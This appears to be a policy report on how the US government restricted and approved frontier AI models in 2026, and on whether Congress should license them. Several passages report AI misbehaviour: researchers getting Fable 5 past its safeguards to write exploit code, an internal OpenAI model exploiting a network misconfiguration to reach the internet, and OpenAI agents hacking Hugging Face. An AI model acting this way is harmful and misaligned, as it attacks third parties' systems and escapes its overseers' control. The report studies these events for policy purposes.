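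Most of the facts came from Anthropic. It wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including GPT-5.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has not published an analysis that contradicts it.

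The administration says Amazon raised a serious concern and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) also reported his explanation that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export license applications, did not have to sign off on a letter of this kind. The Commerce Department could therefore act alone and within hours.

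Access returned in stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list and to its own foreign employees. Anthropic described the recipients as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, while Reddie (2026) described them as major firms and government agencies. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place but did not explain what had changed, and he reserved the right to alter the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version built for the public, remained unavailable, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. This order makes sense if the concern was who used the model.

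On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick ended the license requirement for both models (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his wording). Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens user requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often. By Anthropic's account, CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the earlier safeguards justified a worldwide restriction.

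In the same announcement, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to important models, help from its own staff in testing them, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this continued older work, and nothing on the public record shows that Commerce demanded any of it. But Commerce had not published any criteria for lifting the restriction, so outsiders cannot tell which of these promises, if any, helped to end it.

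Lutnick himself described the outcome as an approval, writing on X that Commerce had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

The government used no legal power in its dealings with OpenAI. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on June 24. According to an Axios source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of government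 had tested and approved it.

The stated reason for intervening was security. According to a source in the same account, officials acted because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI's own results partly support this concern. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the largest version as the company's most capable model yet for cybersecurity, competitive with an earlier Mythos model on a test of exploiting software flaws. In trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack without human help. OpenAI concluded that the model fell short of the company's own "critical" danger level.

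The limited release began on June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. About 20 organizations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and OpenAI did not name them. Accounts differ on how they qualified. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean it only sent a list. But Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that customers first needed government clearance.

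OpenAI complied but said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default. It accepted the request because it saw this as the best route to a wide release within weeks. Some of the president's allies also objected. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, warned that limiting access to the best American models would depart from the president's own strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

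On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" after further meetings and testing by CAISI. OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. It released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. That day, Altman told CNBC about a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had made many changes during the talks.

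A White House official rejected this description, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release were entirely up to the company. This was legally correct for OpenAI, which had received no order, but it is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's post about approving Fable 5 from about a week earlier.

*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that by mid-July Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak, also needed government approval for their lists of partners. The decisions would go through a new government program called Gold Eagle. The White House again described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

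Approving customers gives officials leverage that the licensing bills mostly would not. Suppose two banks compete for the same clients and only one gets early access to a model that finds flaws in banking software. That bank can repair its systems weeks before the other. An official could use the partner list to help a friend without interfering with the developer's application.

### A framework that the public has not seen

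The administration finished the voluntary framework by its early August deadline but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given officials feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), although a White House official said the government was talking to "many more" companies. On August 4, White House staff went through the document with a group of firms. The staff did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so participants have had to rely largely on memory, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September.

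Much of what outsiders know comes from people who attended such meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either criterion. During the 30-day review, developers would limit their own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. Several officials from across the administration would take part. It remained unclear who could become a trusted partner, including whether foreign governments could.

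The framework does not cover open models. This spares university groups and small firms that publish their weights, but it is a strange choice for security because nobody can recall published weights.

The executive order classifies the cyber test, which is reasonable. An adversary could learn from a detailed test what the government fears most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. The order does not classify the framework. Asked about this, the White House official told Axios that having unclassified material "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone. The official's answer included no security reason for that choice.

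A developer outside the meetings, like Larkspur, cannot tell whether its next model will need a review, which makes it hard to plan a launch or reassure investors. If officials treat it worse than a competitor, it cannot show that they departed from the rules, because the rules are secret and it has no copy. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller developers and those with open models complained of being left to guess. Their largest competitors had already commented on the draft.

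On September 9, ARI (2026) and other groups asked the president to release the framework. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, starting with which models the framework covers.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September the administration shifted its emphasis again, toward letting companies supervise themselves. That month, AI companies disclosed more cases of their models breaking into or probing outside systems, including government websites, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI made that decision itself.

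The next day Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the commitments, under which participating companies would maintain internal controls and dedicated oversight teams, hire independent external auditors, and have an independent committee review the findings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also reports. None of the listed commitments requires official approval of a model or settles who gets early access.

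Trump also signed an executive order that day, separate from the accord. The order makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

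By October 9 the White House had also unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Trump presented it as a coordinating body for consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*. A coordinating role does not include the power to approve models, and an executive order cannot give the force a power over private companies that no statute provides. To stop a release, it would have to do what officials did in June, and either ask the company or find an agency with a usable law.

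### The case for a short delay

The administration's actions are easiest to justify as a way to give defenders more time. When a model can find flaws in widely used software, releasing it to everyone gives attackers and defenders the same tool at once, but defenders need longer because they have to write a fix and install it on every machine. Giving the model only to power companies, banks and government agencies for the first few weeks can reduce the damage. The drawback for most of the public is a short wait for a better chatbot.

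The delays were also much shorter than the 90 days that S. 5616 would have allowed for a review. OpenAI's delay lasted 13 days, and the export controls lasted 18. Although Mayer Brown had doubts about the law, it accepted that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

This defense works better for GPT-5.6 than for Fable 5. OpenAI had not launched its model, officials used the time to test it, and the company kept talking to them. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic had already spent weeks looking for weaknesses in the model's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others. Businesses that had started using Fable 5 lost access on a Friday evening. Lutnick's restriction applied "until further notice", so they could not know that it would last less than three weeks.

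Anthropic wrote in its June 12 statement that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected that nobody could meet the standard the order implied. Every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, and if one is enough to justify a recall, officials could recall any leading model whenever they liked.

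### Adam Conner's charge of licensing in all but name

In August, Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made the fullest case against the administration in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that together they do, because the president now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner thinks the export controls also changed what "voluntary" meant, because a developer that saw what happened to Anthropic will assume that an order may follow a polite request.

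Kessler more or less confirmed this in July, when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that any company tempted to ignore the executive order's process now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models. Because Kessler administers the export controls, his answer is better evidence for Conner's charge than a critic's inference would be.

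Conner's claim about OpenAI's motives is weaker. He is certain that the company took note of Anthropic's treatment before it agreed to the limited release. It surely did, but Axios reported that OpenAI was already working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic lost its models. OpenAI might have accepted the request regardless of Anthropic's treatment, to keep officials friendly or because it shared some of their concerns.

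Still, the charge holds for June and July. OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but it waited for officials to finish. It had good reason to think Commerce could block the release with a single letter if it didn't wait. It is less clear whether companies have waited in the same way since August, because the framework is secret.

Conner then describes how a dishonest administration could abuse such a system. It could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and leave out the Democratic National Committee, giving only one party the most capable model in the months before an election. That party could use the model to write and test messages or to find holes in its own computer security, and voters might never learn of the arrangement. Conner also imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which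 his family has invested, and officials who secretly demand changes to what a model tells its users.

The election example is plausible because its main conditions already exist. In 2026, officials helped choose early users without publishing criteria, and OpenAI did not name its first 20 or so partners. But secrecy would be harder to maintain than Conner suggests. The developer has to set up each partner's account, so its staff would know that one party had access, and some of them would probably tell a reporter.

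### Whether politics influenced the decisions

Conner presents the party committees as a hypothetical, and no public evidence shows that officials made any of the 2026 decisions for a political reason. Conner also allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

There are reasons to suspect that the government singled Anthropic out. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the two sides were fighting in court. Just Security noted that some people suspected unfair treatment because of this dispute, but the publication offered no proof. The hardest fact for the administration to explain is that GPT-5.5 stayed on the market even though, according to Anthropic's tests, it could do everything that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. This too may have an innocent explanation.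 Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so officials may have feared that a minor flaw in its safeguards would lead to a larger one.

Other facts suggest that the government had no vendetta against Anthropic and was not trying to ruin it, though it may have wanted to frighten the company into cooperating. By early May the White House was developing guidance to let agencies use new Anthropic models despite the Pentagon's designation. Within two weeks of the June 12 letter, officials had also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and four days later they lifted the controls on Anthropic completely. Anthropic was also one of the three companies that commented on the draft framework.

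The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the government published little that could have contained any. It did not release the June 12 letter, the technical assessment behind it or the framework. A bank that asked for early access to GPT-5.6 and heard nothing would have had no published criteria to cite and no public list to check for its competitors.

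## Deciding whether to require permission at all

The events of 2026 could lead a drafter either to write a licensing law that limits what officials may do when they hold back a model, or to reject licensing and rely on other tools. The choice depends on how much harm licensing would prevent and how much damage an official could do with the power to refuse a license.

### Harm that no fine or lawsuit can undo

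Most laws let people act and then punish them if they hurt someone. This works badly when the harm is too large for anyone to repair, or includes deaths, which money cannot undo. Suppose a company with $2 billion in assets releases a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but a court cannot collect more than the company owns, so the company's expected liability is at most $2 million. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it a reason to spend up to $2 million on removing the danger, when the public would gain from spending up to $10 billion.

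Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and 23 co-authors made the first full case for licensing frontier models in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wrote that a license can prevent violations that penalties would only punish afterward. Prevention matters more for frontier models than for most software because a model may have dangerous abilities that its developer did not expect, and users keep finding ways around safeguards. Models also spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within a week people had posted the weights on several websites.

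The same paper describes precedents for requiring approval before a product is finished. In the United States, the builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before testing it, and most laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections.

Licensing also addresses the problem that developers know far more about their models than outsiders do. The applicant bears the burden of proof, so officials don't have to discover the danger themselves. In their September 2026 letter to the Senate, ARI and 19 other organizations complained that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that neither lawmakers nor the public could tell whether companies were keeping their own safety commitments.

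Competition adds to the problem by making caution expensive. A developer recovers much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up, as Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, explains in his newsletter essay *What Should Be Done* (Hyperdimensional, 2026). If Larkspur spends six weeks of that time fixing a flaw and a competitor launches with the same flaw, Larkspur loses customers. A law that makes both companies wait removes this disadvantage. Some companies will accept the loss voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but a drafter cannot assume that all will.

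The usual model for such a law is the Food and Drug Administration. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, warn that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI poorly. A drug is a fixed product, and researchers can count how many patients it harms in a trial. An AI model is harder to define as a product when its developer keeps changing it and customers build other software around it. Nobody can reliably estimate the likelihood of many of the harms either, so an examiner has no equivalent of a drug's side-effect rate to base a decision on.

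*Frontier AI Regulation* also considered a license justified only for the riskiest AI work, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and milder rules seemed inadequate. It expressed concern that licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023, and it called for investment in safety standards and expert regulators because premature rules could lock in mistakes. Mythos has since made the evidence of danger much stronger, but the government was still poorly prepared in June 2026. According to Ball, senior officials had fired a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and its staff had reportedly spent much of the period after Mythos under an order to stop work.

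The September letter asks Congress to have the government, instead of the companies, set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards", and to require independent audits. It does not ask for a license, and a law could do both things while still letting a developer release a model without waiting for an official's approval. The possibility of irreversible harm is a good reason to impose duties that apply before release, such as testing a model and protecting its weights, but Congress can enforce those duties with penalties instead of a license. A license adds something if a developer would rather break the rule and pay the penalty, or if nobody can write an adequate rule in advance and somebody has to judge each model separately.

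### Developers who ignore the law and rivals who obey it

A criminal group will not apply for a license. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, consider the obvious remedy of making data centers report customers who use enormous amounts of computation. They expect it to work less well each year because training keeps getting cheaper. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system to the same level of performance fell 44-fold, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in eight and a half years. Ball expects language models to get cheaper much faster, with large savings within 6 to 18 months. Officials would then have to watch far more people, because more could afford to train such models.

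Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a license might gain "a few years", which they consider a small benefit, but it could be a large one. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, even one year gives hospitals time to fix many of those flaws before criminals can train something similar. But the head start lasts only until a developer beyond the law's reach catches up. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests applying the rules to any model offered to a country's residents, so that a company gains little by moving abroad. This would work on a foreign company that wants American customers, but it would not stop a hostile government or someone who steals a model.

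The other main objection is that licensing would concentrate power. If only a handful of companies are allowed to build the best models, thousands of products will depend on the same few models, and one security flaw could expose all of those products. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a job applicant might be rejected everywhere because every employer used the same hiring tool, and that a few companies would decide what chatbots are allowed to say.

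Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, worries most that employees of a licensed developer could work with the full model while everyone else gets a restricted service. Full access becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful, so Howard expects ambitious people to try to steal the weights or get jobs where they control them. Others would seek posts in the agency that grants the licenses, because Howard thinks its board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

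Licensing could fail to stop determined developers and still crush competition if honest startups obeyed the law and criminals ignored it. The size of the effect on competition is less certain. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model even without licensing costs, so the extra expense would matter most to smaller developers that the law covered by accident or because its threshold was low.

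Howard would regulate the use of AI instead of its development. He reasons that a model is a mathematical function and harms nobody until someone uses it, so the law should punish harmful uses and require disclosure when a company connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. Events in 2026 have weakened this argument. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, describes how an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration in September and gained limited access to the internet, without any customer misusing it. Howard could answer that running a model in a company's own laboratory is also use, but then rules about use would have to cover the laboratory. A drafter can also regulate both development and use. A Lawfare article gives the example of aviation, where the government approves new airplanes and separately decides who may fly them.

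A license might also address the wrong cause of a harm. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about pandemics and came away with the names of four dangerous germs and advice on obtaining them. Guha and colleagues found much the same information on Wikipedia. If a would-be attacker's main difficulty is getting materials and laboratory space, regulating the suppliers and laboratories would make more sense. Guha and colleagues also note that people had similar fears about amateur biologists around 2010 that did not come true.

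Guha and colleagues drew their evidence from the models of 2023. Their argument is much weaker for the cyberattacks that worried officials in 2026 than it was for those chatbots, because Wikipedia is no substitute for a model that can write code to break into a browser. But it is still useful to ask, as they do, whether obeying a rule is feasible and whether it would substantially reduce the harm it targets at a reasonable cost. A bill meant to prevent bioweapons, bias and invasions of privacy with a single license would probably fail both tests.

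The libertarian Cato Institute is more concerned about what the government might do. In October, Londono (2026) warned in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies had few clear limits and endangered constitutionally protected expression. Larkspur could sue an official who demanded different answers about the president, but the lawsuit might not end licensing. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, the First Amendment may protect some algorithms and outputs without ruling out regulation.

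In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by Cato in November, Londono (2026) called for light federal rules and noted that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. His October warning could also support a statute, because a law can limit a power that officials already use.

### Replacing informal approval with law

By the summer of 2026, people who disliked licensing had a new reason to want legislation. Ball argued on June 26 that the country already had an involuntary licensing system and that nobody knew its requirements, including the officials running it. He compared AI companies to cryptocurrency firms under the Biden administration, when enough unpredictable enforcement had led even most of the crypto industry's committed libertarians to prefer clear regulation.

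In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) agreed that legislation was urgent. He wrote that even if the government was right to act against Fable 5, it had improvised with powers that nobody had designed for frontier AI and had given Anthropic no due process. The law firm Steptoe noted that companies could not even apply for early access to GPT-5.6.

A statute could specify what evidence Larkspur must submit, set a deadline for the decision and let a judge review a refusal. An official who disliked the company would then have to work within those limits or openly break them.

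Ball wrongly predicted that officials would refuse every request for a public release until they had a safety standard. Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days after his essay appeared, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 nine days after that. But the administration had still not published a standard, so a developer with fewer friends in government could not count on the same treatment.

A new law does not automatically cancel officials' existing powers, which weakens this argument for a statute. Larkspur could get its license and receive an export-control letter the same day, leaving it with two obstacles instead of one. To reduce arbitrary power, the statute would also have to stop officials from using other laws to block a model they had already approved, at least without new evidence.

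Congress could pass a simpler bill forbidding agencies to restrict Americans' access to a model without express authority from Congress. This would end the informal system without creating a formal one. It would also leave the government with little power to act against the next model like Mythos, and both Ball and Bullock think the danger from such models is real. A court or a new president could end the informal practices of 2026 fairly quickly, whereas a licensing law would probably remain in force until Congress repealed it.

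Ball wants legislation, but he prefers other remedies to a government license for each model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large developers publish a safety framework, and he would make this a national requirement. Government-certified private auditors would check whether each company followed its framework and how it supervised AI systems that help build their successors. A company that passed could get some protection from lawsuits, or the government could buy models only from companies with a certificate. He thinks private auditors could pay higher salaries than the government and adopt new methods faster. Ball disclosed that he was about to join OpenAI and was affiliated with Fathom, which he lists among the organizations already forming such a system.

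His proposal would regulate the company instead of each model, as *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) had already recommended, partly because a developer makes many models and might eventually update their weights every hour. An official would have fewer decisions to abuse, but each would give the official more leverage over the company. If Larkspur needs a license for each model, a refusal blocks one product, while losing a company-wide certificate could damage its entire business. Ball also considers making certification compulsory for the largest developers, which would turn it into a license even if a private auditor issued it.

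### What a hostile official could do with the alternatives

The policies that give a hostile official the least power generally also do the least to prevent a sudden disaster. The table shows how each would work if an official wanted to hurt Larkspur, and how a reckless developer could get around it.

| Policy | If the office never answers Larkspur | A hostile official's best move | A reckless developer's best move |
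|---|---|---|---|
| License | Larkspur must wait | Keep delaying | Train in secret or abroad |
| Published safety framework | Larkspur can release its model | Keep rejecting the document as inadequate | Publish vague promises |
| Mandatory audit | Larkspur can release its model, unless it needs a certificate first | Put pressure on the auditor | Hire a lenient auditor |
| Liability | Larkspur can release its model | Encourage lawsuits | Release the model and go bankrupt if it causes a disaster |
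| Power only to halt | Larkspur can release its model | Threaten an order just before the launch | Release the model before officials notice |

If developers only have to publish a framework, officials have little to withhold, but developers also have little to do. Bullock notes that xAI satisfied California's law with a document that described its safety practices only briefly and in general terms. The draft Great American AI Act would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these documents, which would make it harder for developers to comply with vague promises. But an official could use that power to reject Larkspur's framework five times while accepting a similar one from a friend. A checklist of required contents would leave less room for such favoritism than a general standard of quality.

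The government can learn more from audits, though it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. AI companies pay the auditors under the Illinois law, and Bullock expects those auditors to compete by causing their customers as little trouble as possible. Lorica mentions the credit-rating agencies that gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the financial crisis while taking payment from the banks that sold them. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects competition to improve the auditors, since no developer wants one known for being slow or incompetent. Bullock and King could both be right, because a developer might well want an auditor that is quick, skilled and easy to satisfy. King also relies on the government's power to revoke a bad auditor's license, which a hostile official could use against an honest auditor.

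An auditor with access to all of Larkspur's records would also learn many of its secrets. If officials may demand everything the auditor has seen, they could search the files for something embarrassing. The law should therefore say what an auditor must report and what it must keep confidential. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) still favors government-supervised audits and mandatory reports of harmful incidents, because they would help the government check companies' claims without hiring many more staff.

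Liability gives the executive branch the least control, since a judge or jury decides whether the company has to pay. An official could encourage people to sue Larkspur but could not order a court to rule against it. Ball's liability protection would return some of that control to the government, because whoever certified the auditors would influence which companies got protection. Liability is also difficult to apply. Lorica asks how a court should divide the blame between a model's developer and the company that built a product with it, and how insurers should price risks with so little history. Courts also cannot recover the full damages from a company that causes more damage than it can pay for.

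If officials can only order a halt, Larkspur receives a signed order that it can challenge in court, unless a threat is enough to make it cooperate. A statute can also limit the power to emergencies, as the July FRONTIER Act would. But officials may use such a blunt power when a smaller measure would be enough. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls for options between those extremes. A drafter could, for example, let officials suspend one dangerous feature while the rest of the model stays available.

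### The factual disagreements behind the choice

Both sides accept that a model's danger depends on what people could do without it. *Frontier AI Regulation* would count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increased the risk, and Guha and colleagues apply the same idea to Wikipedia. Researchers can measure part of that increase by giving one group a model and another group only ordinary sources, then comparing what they achieve. The results could justify requiring a license for models unusually good at cyberattacks even if they did not justify requiring one for biology.

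People also disagree about how much examiners could discover before a release. If a model's abilities can surprise its own developer, they can surprise a government tester too. *Frontier AI Regulation* quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that some abilities appear only after a developer deploys a model to a million people. Ball thinks safeguards also improve through large-scale use. If they are right, examiners would miss some of the dangers that are supposed to justify a license, and the ability to withdraw a model quickly would matter more. Better tests before release would strengthen the case for a license.

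The case for a license also depends on how long it takes others to copy a frontier model. *Frontier AI Regulation* assumes that training will continue to need large resources, and says that governments might have to focus on use and defense if millions of people could afford to train such models. A license that delays a dangerous capability by three years might justify considerable political risk, but a three-month delay would do so only if it protected something very valuable.

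There is also disagreement about how fast people adopt AI once it exists. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous. One example of the danger is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases, although it had appeared accurate in earlier tests. If hospitals, banks and power companies adopt AI slowly, regulators have time to write rules for each use. But attackers can use AI before their targets do, so slow adoption offers little protection and may even leave the targets with weaker defenses.

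How officials would behave without a licensing law is the hardest thing to predict. Such a law would give presidents a new power if courts stop the government from using export controls to block American models. If courts allow that use, presidents will have much of that power whatever Congress decides, and Congress could use a licensing law to add deadlines, published criteria and a right of appeal.

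## Setting the threshold: which firms, universities and open projects need a license

If Congress passes a licensing law, a coverage threshold will determine which developers need a license. It could be based on a measure such as the computation used to build a model, the developer's revenue, or what the model can do. Computation is the easiest to write into a statute, as Altman told senators in 2023, but it has become a poor guide to which models are dangerous. A high computation threshold can miss some of the best models in the world, but setting it low would require university laboratories to get licenses.

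### Thresholds in the bills and in existing laws

S. 5616, a U.S. Senate bill from December 2024, covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations. The model also had to be either "broadly capable, general-purpose, and able to complete a variety of downstream tasks" or designed for work in biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities.

The list of dangerous fields would have caught very little, because a specialized model also had to pass 10^26 operations. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute, Nvidia and university scientists released in February 2025, has 40 billion weights and was trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in 2025, set a separate reporting threshold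 of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A drafter worried about biology needs a separate, lower threshold for it, and should expect that threshold to cover universities.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also starts at 10^26 operations, but adds two tiers based on money. Any developer above the computation threshold would publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents. A developer would count as "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years, and would then also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, for which the revenue and spending thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, would need a licensed verification organization. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor,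 said the bill focused on "the handful of companies" at the top, according to Ripon Advance.

The tiers have a gap because a developer must meet both the revenue and the spending tests to leave the lowest one. A company that raises $5 billion from investors, spends it all on training and sells nothing would stay there. The bill's definition of an affiliate widens the gap. The bill adds a developer's revenue and spending to those of its affiliates, but defines an affiliate as a company linked to another "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. A rich company could put its training in such a subsidiary, keep the revenue in the parent, and argue that neither is a large developer. A court might well reject the argument, but adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would prevent it.

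According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan's November revision added a category of catastrophic risk covering AI that improves itself. Anyone working on the new version should check whether it kept these clauses.

California has tried two designs. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, the vetoed S.B. 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A state agency could have changed the operations threshold from 2027. S.B. 53, which became law in 2025, kept the 10^26 threshold but replaced the training cost test with one based on the developer's annual revenue. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue have extra duties. An earlier draft set the revenue figure at $100 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

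Even when a law covers a developer, it may not cover a particular incident. When OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California said the incident fell below S.B. 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI's revenue is far above the law's $500 million cutoff, so the incident was probably excluded because the law counts losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. FRONTIER's definition of a critical safety incident includes "loss of control" without requiring an injury.

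The European Union sets its threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft, but it does not need a license. It can also argue that its model poses no such risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model it considers dangerous. A mistake about coverage does much less harm under this law than under a licensing law, because a developer covered by mistake has more paperwork but can still release its model.

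| Law or bill | Threshold | What a covered developer faces | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (lapsed) | 10^26 operations, plus broad ability or a listed field | Test before release; officials can prohibit release | Congress, after advice from Commerce |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 operations, then two tiers by revenue and spending | Reports, then audits, then a licensed verification organization | An under secretary, who can only raise it |
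| S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations and a cost of $100 million | Safety duties, but no license | A state agency, for the number of operations |
| S.B. 53 | 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Incident reports; a published framework for large companies | California's legislature |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation | Notification, testing and security | European Commission |

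### Who may move the threshold

The last column matters because an official who can change a threshold can set it to include or exclude a particular company. An early draft of S.B. 53 let California's attorney general redefine a "large developer" by regulation, to keep the law up to date with technology (California Assembly), but the legislature removed that power. S. 5616 would also have left changes to legislators. Commerce would have sent Congress recommendations at least every two years, and Congress would have had to pass a new law to adopt them.

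FRONTIER's under secretary could raise any of the thresholds but never lower them. This would protect Larkspur from an official who wanted to move it into a stricter tier. But an official could still favor a friendly company that had spent $10.5 billion by raising the top tier's threshold to $11 billion, which would release the company from supervision. The bill limits this somewhat by requiring a formal regulation, a published explanation of each review and 180 days' notice.

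The same clause requires the under secretary to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances let developers build a dangerous model with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but the under secretary may not lower it. The clause also refers to lettered subsections of the definitions section, but the entries there are numbered. A court could work out which entries Congress meant, but a drafter should fix the labels before the question reaches a court.

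### What 10^26 operations cost

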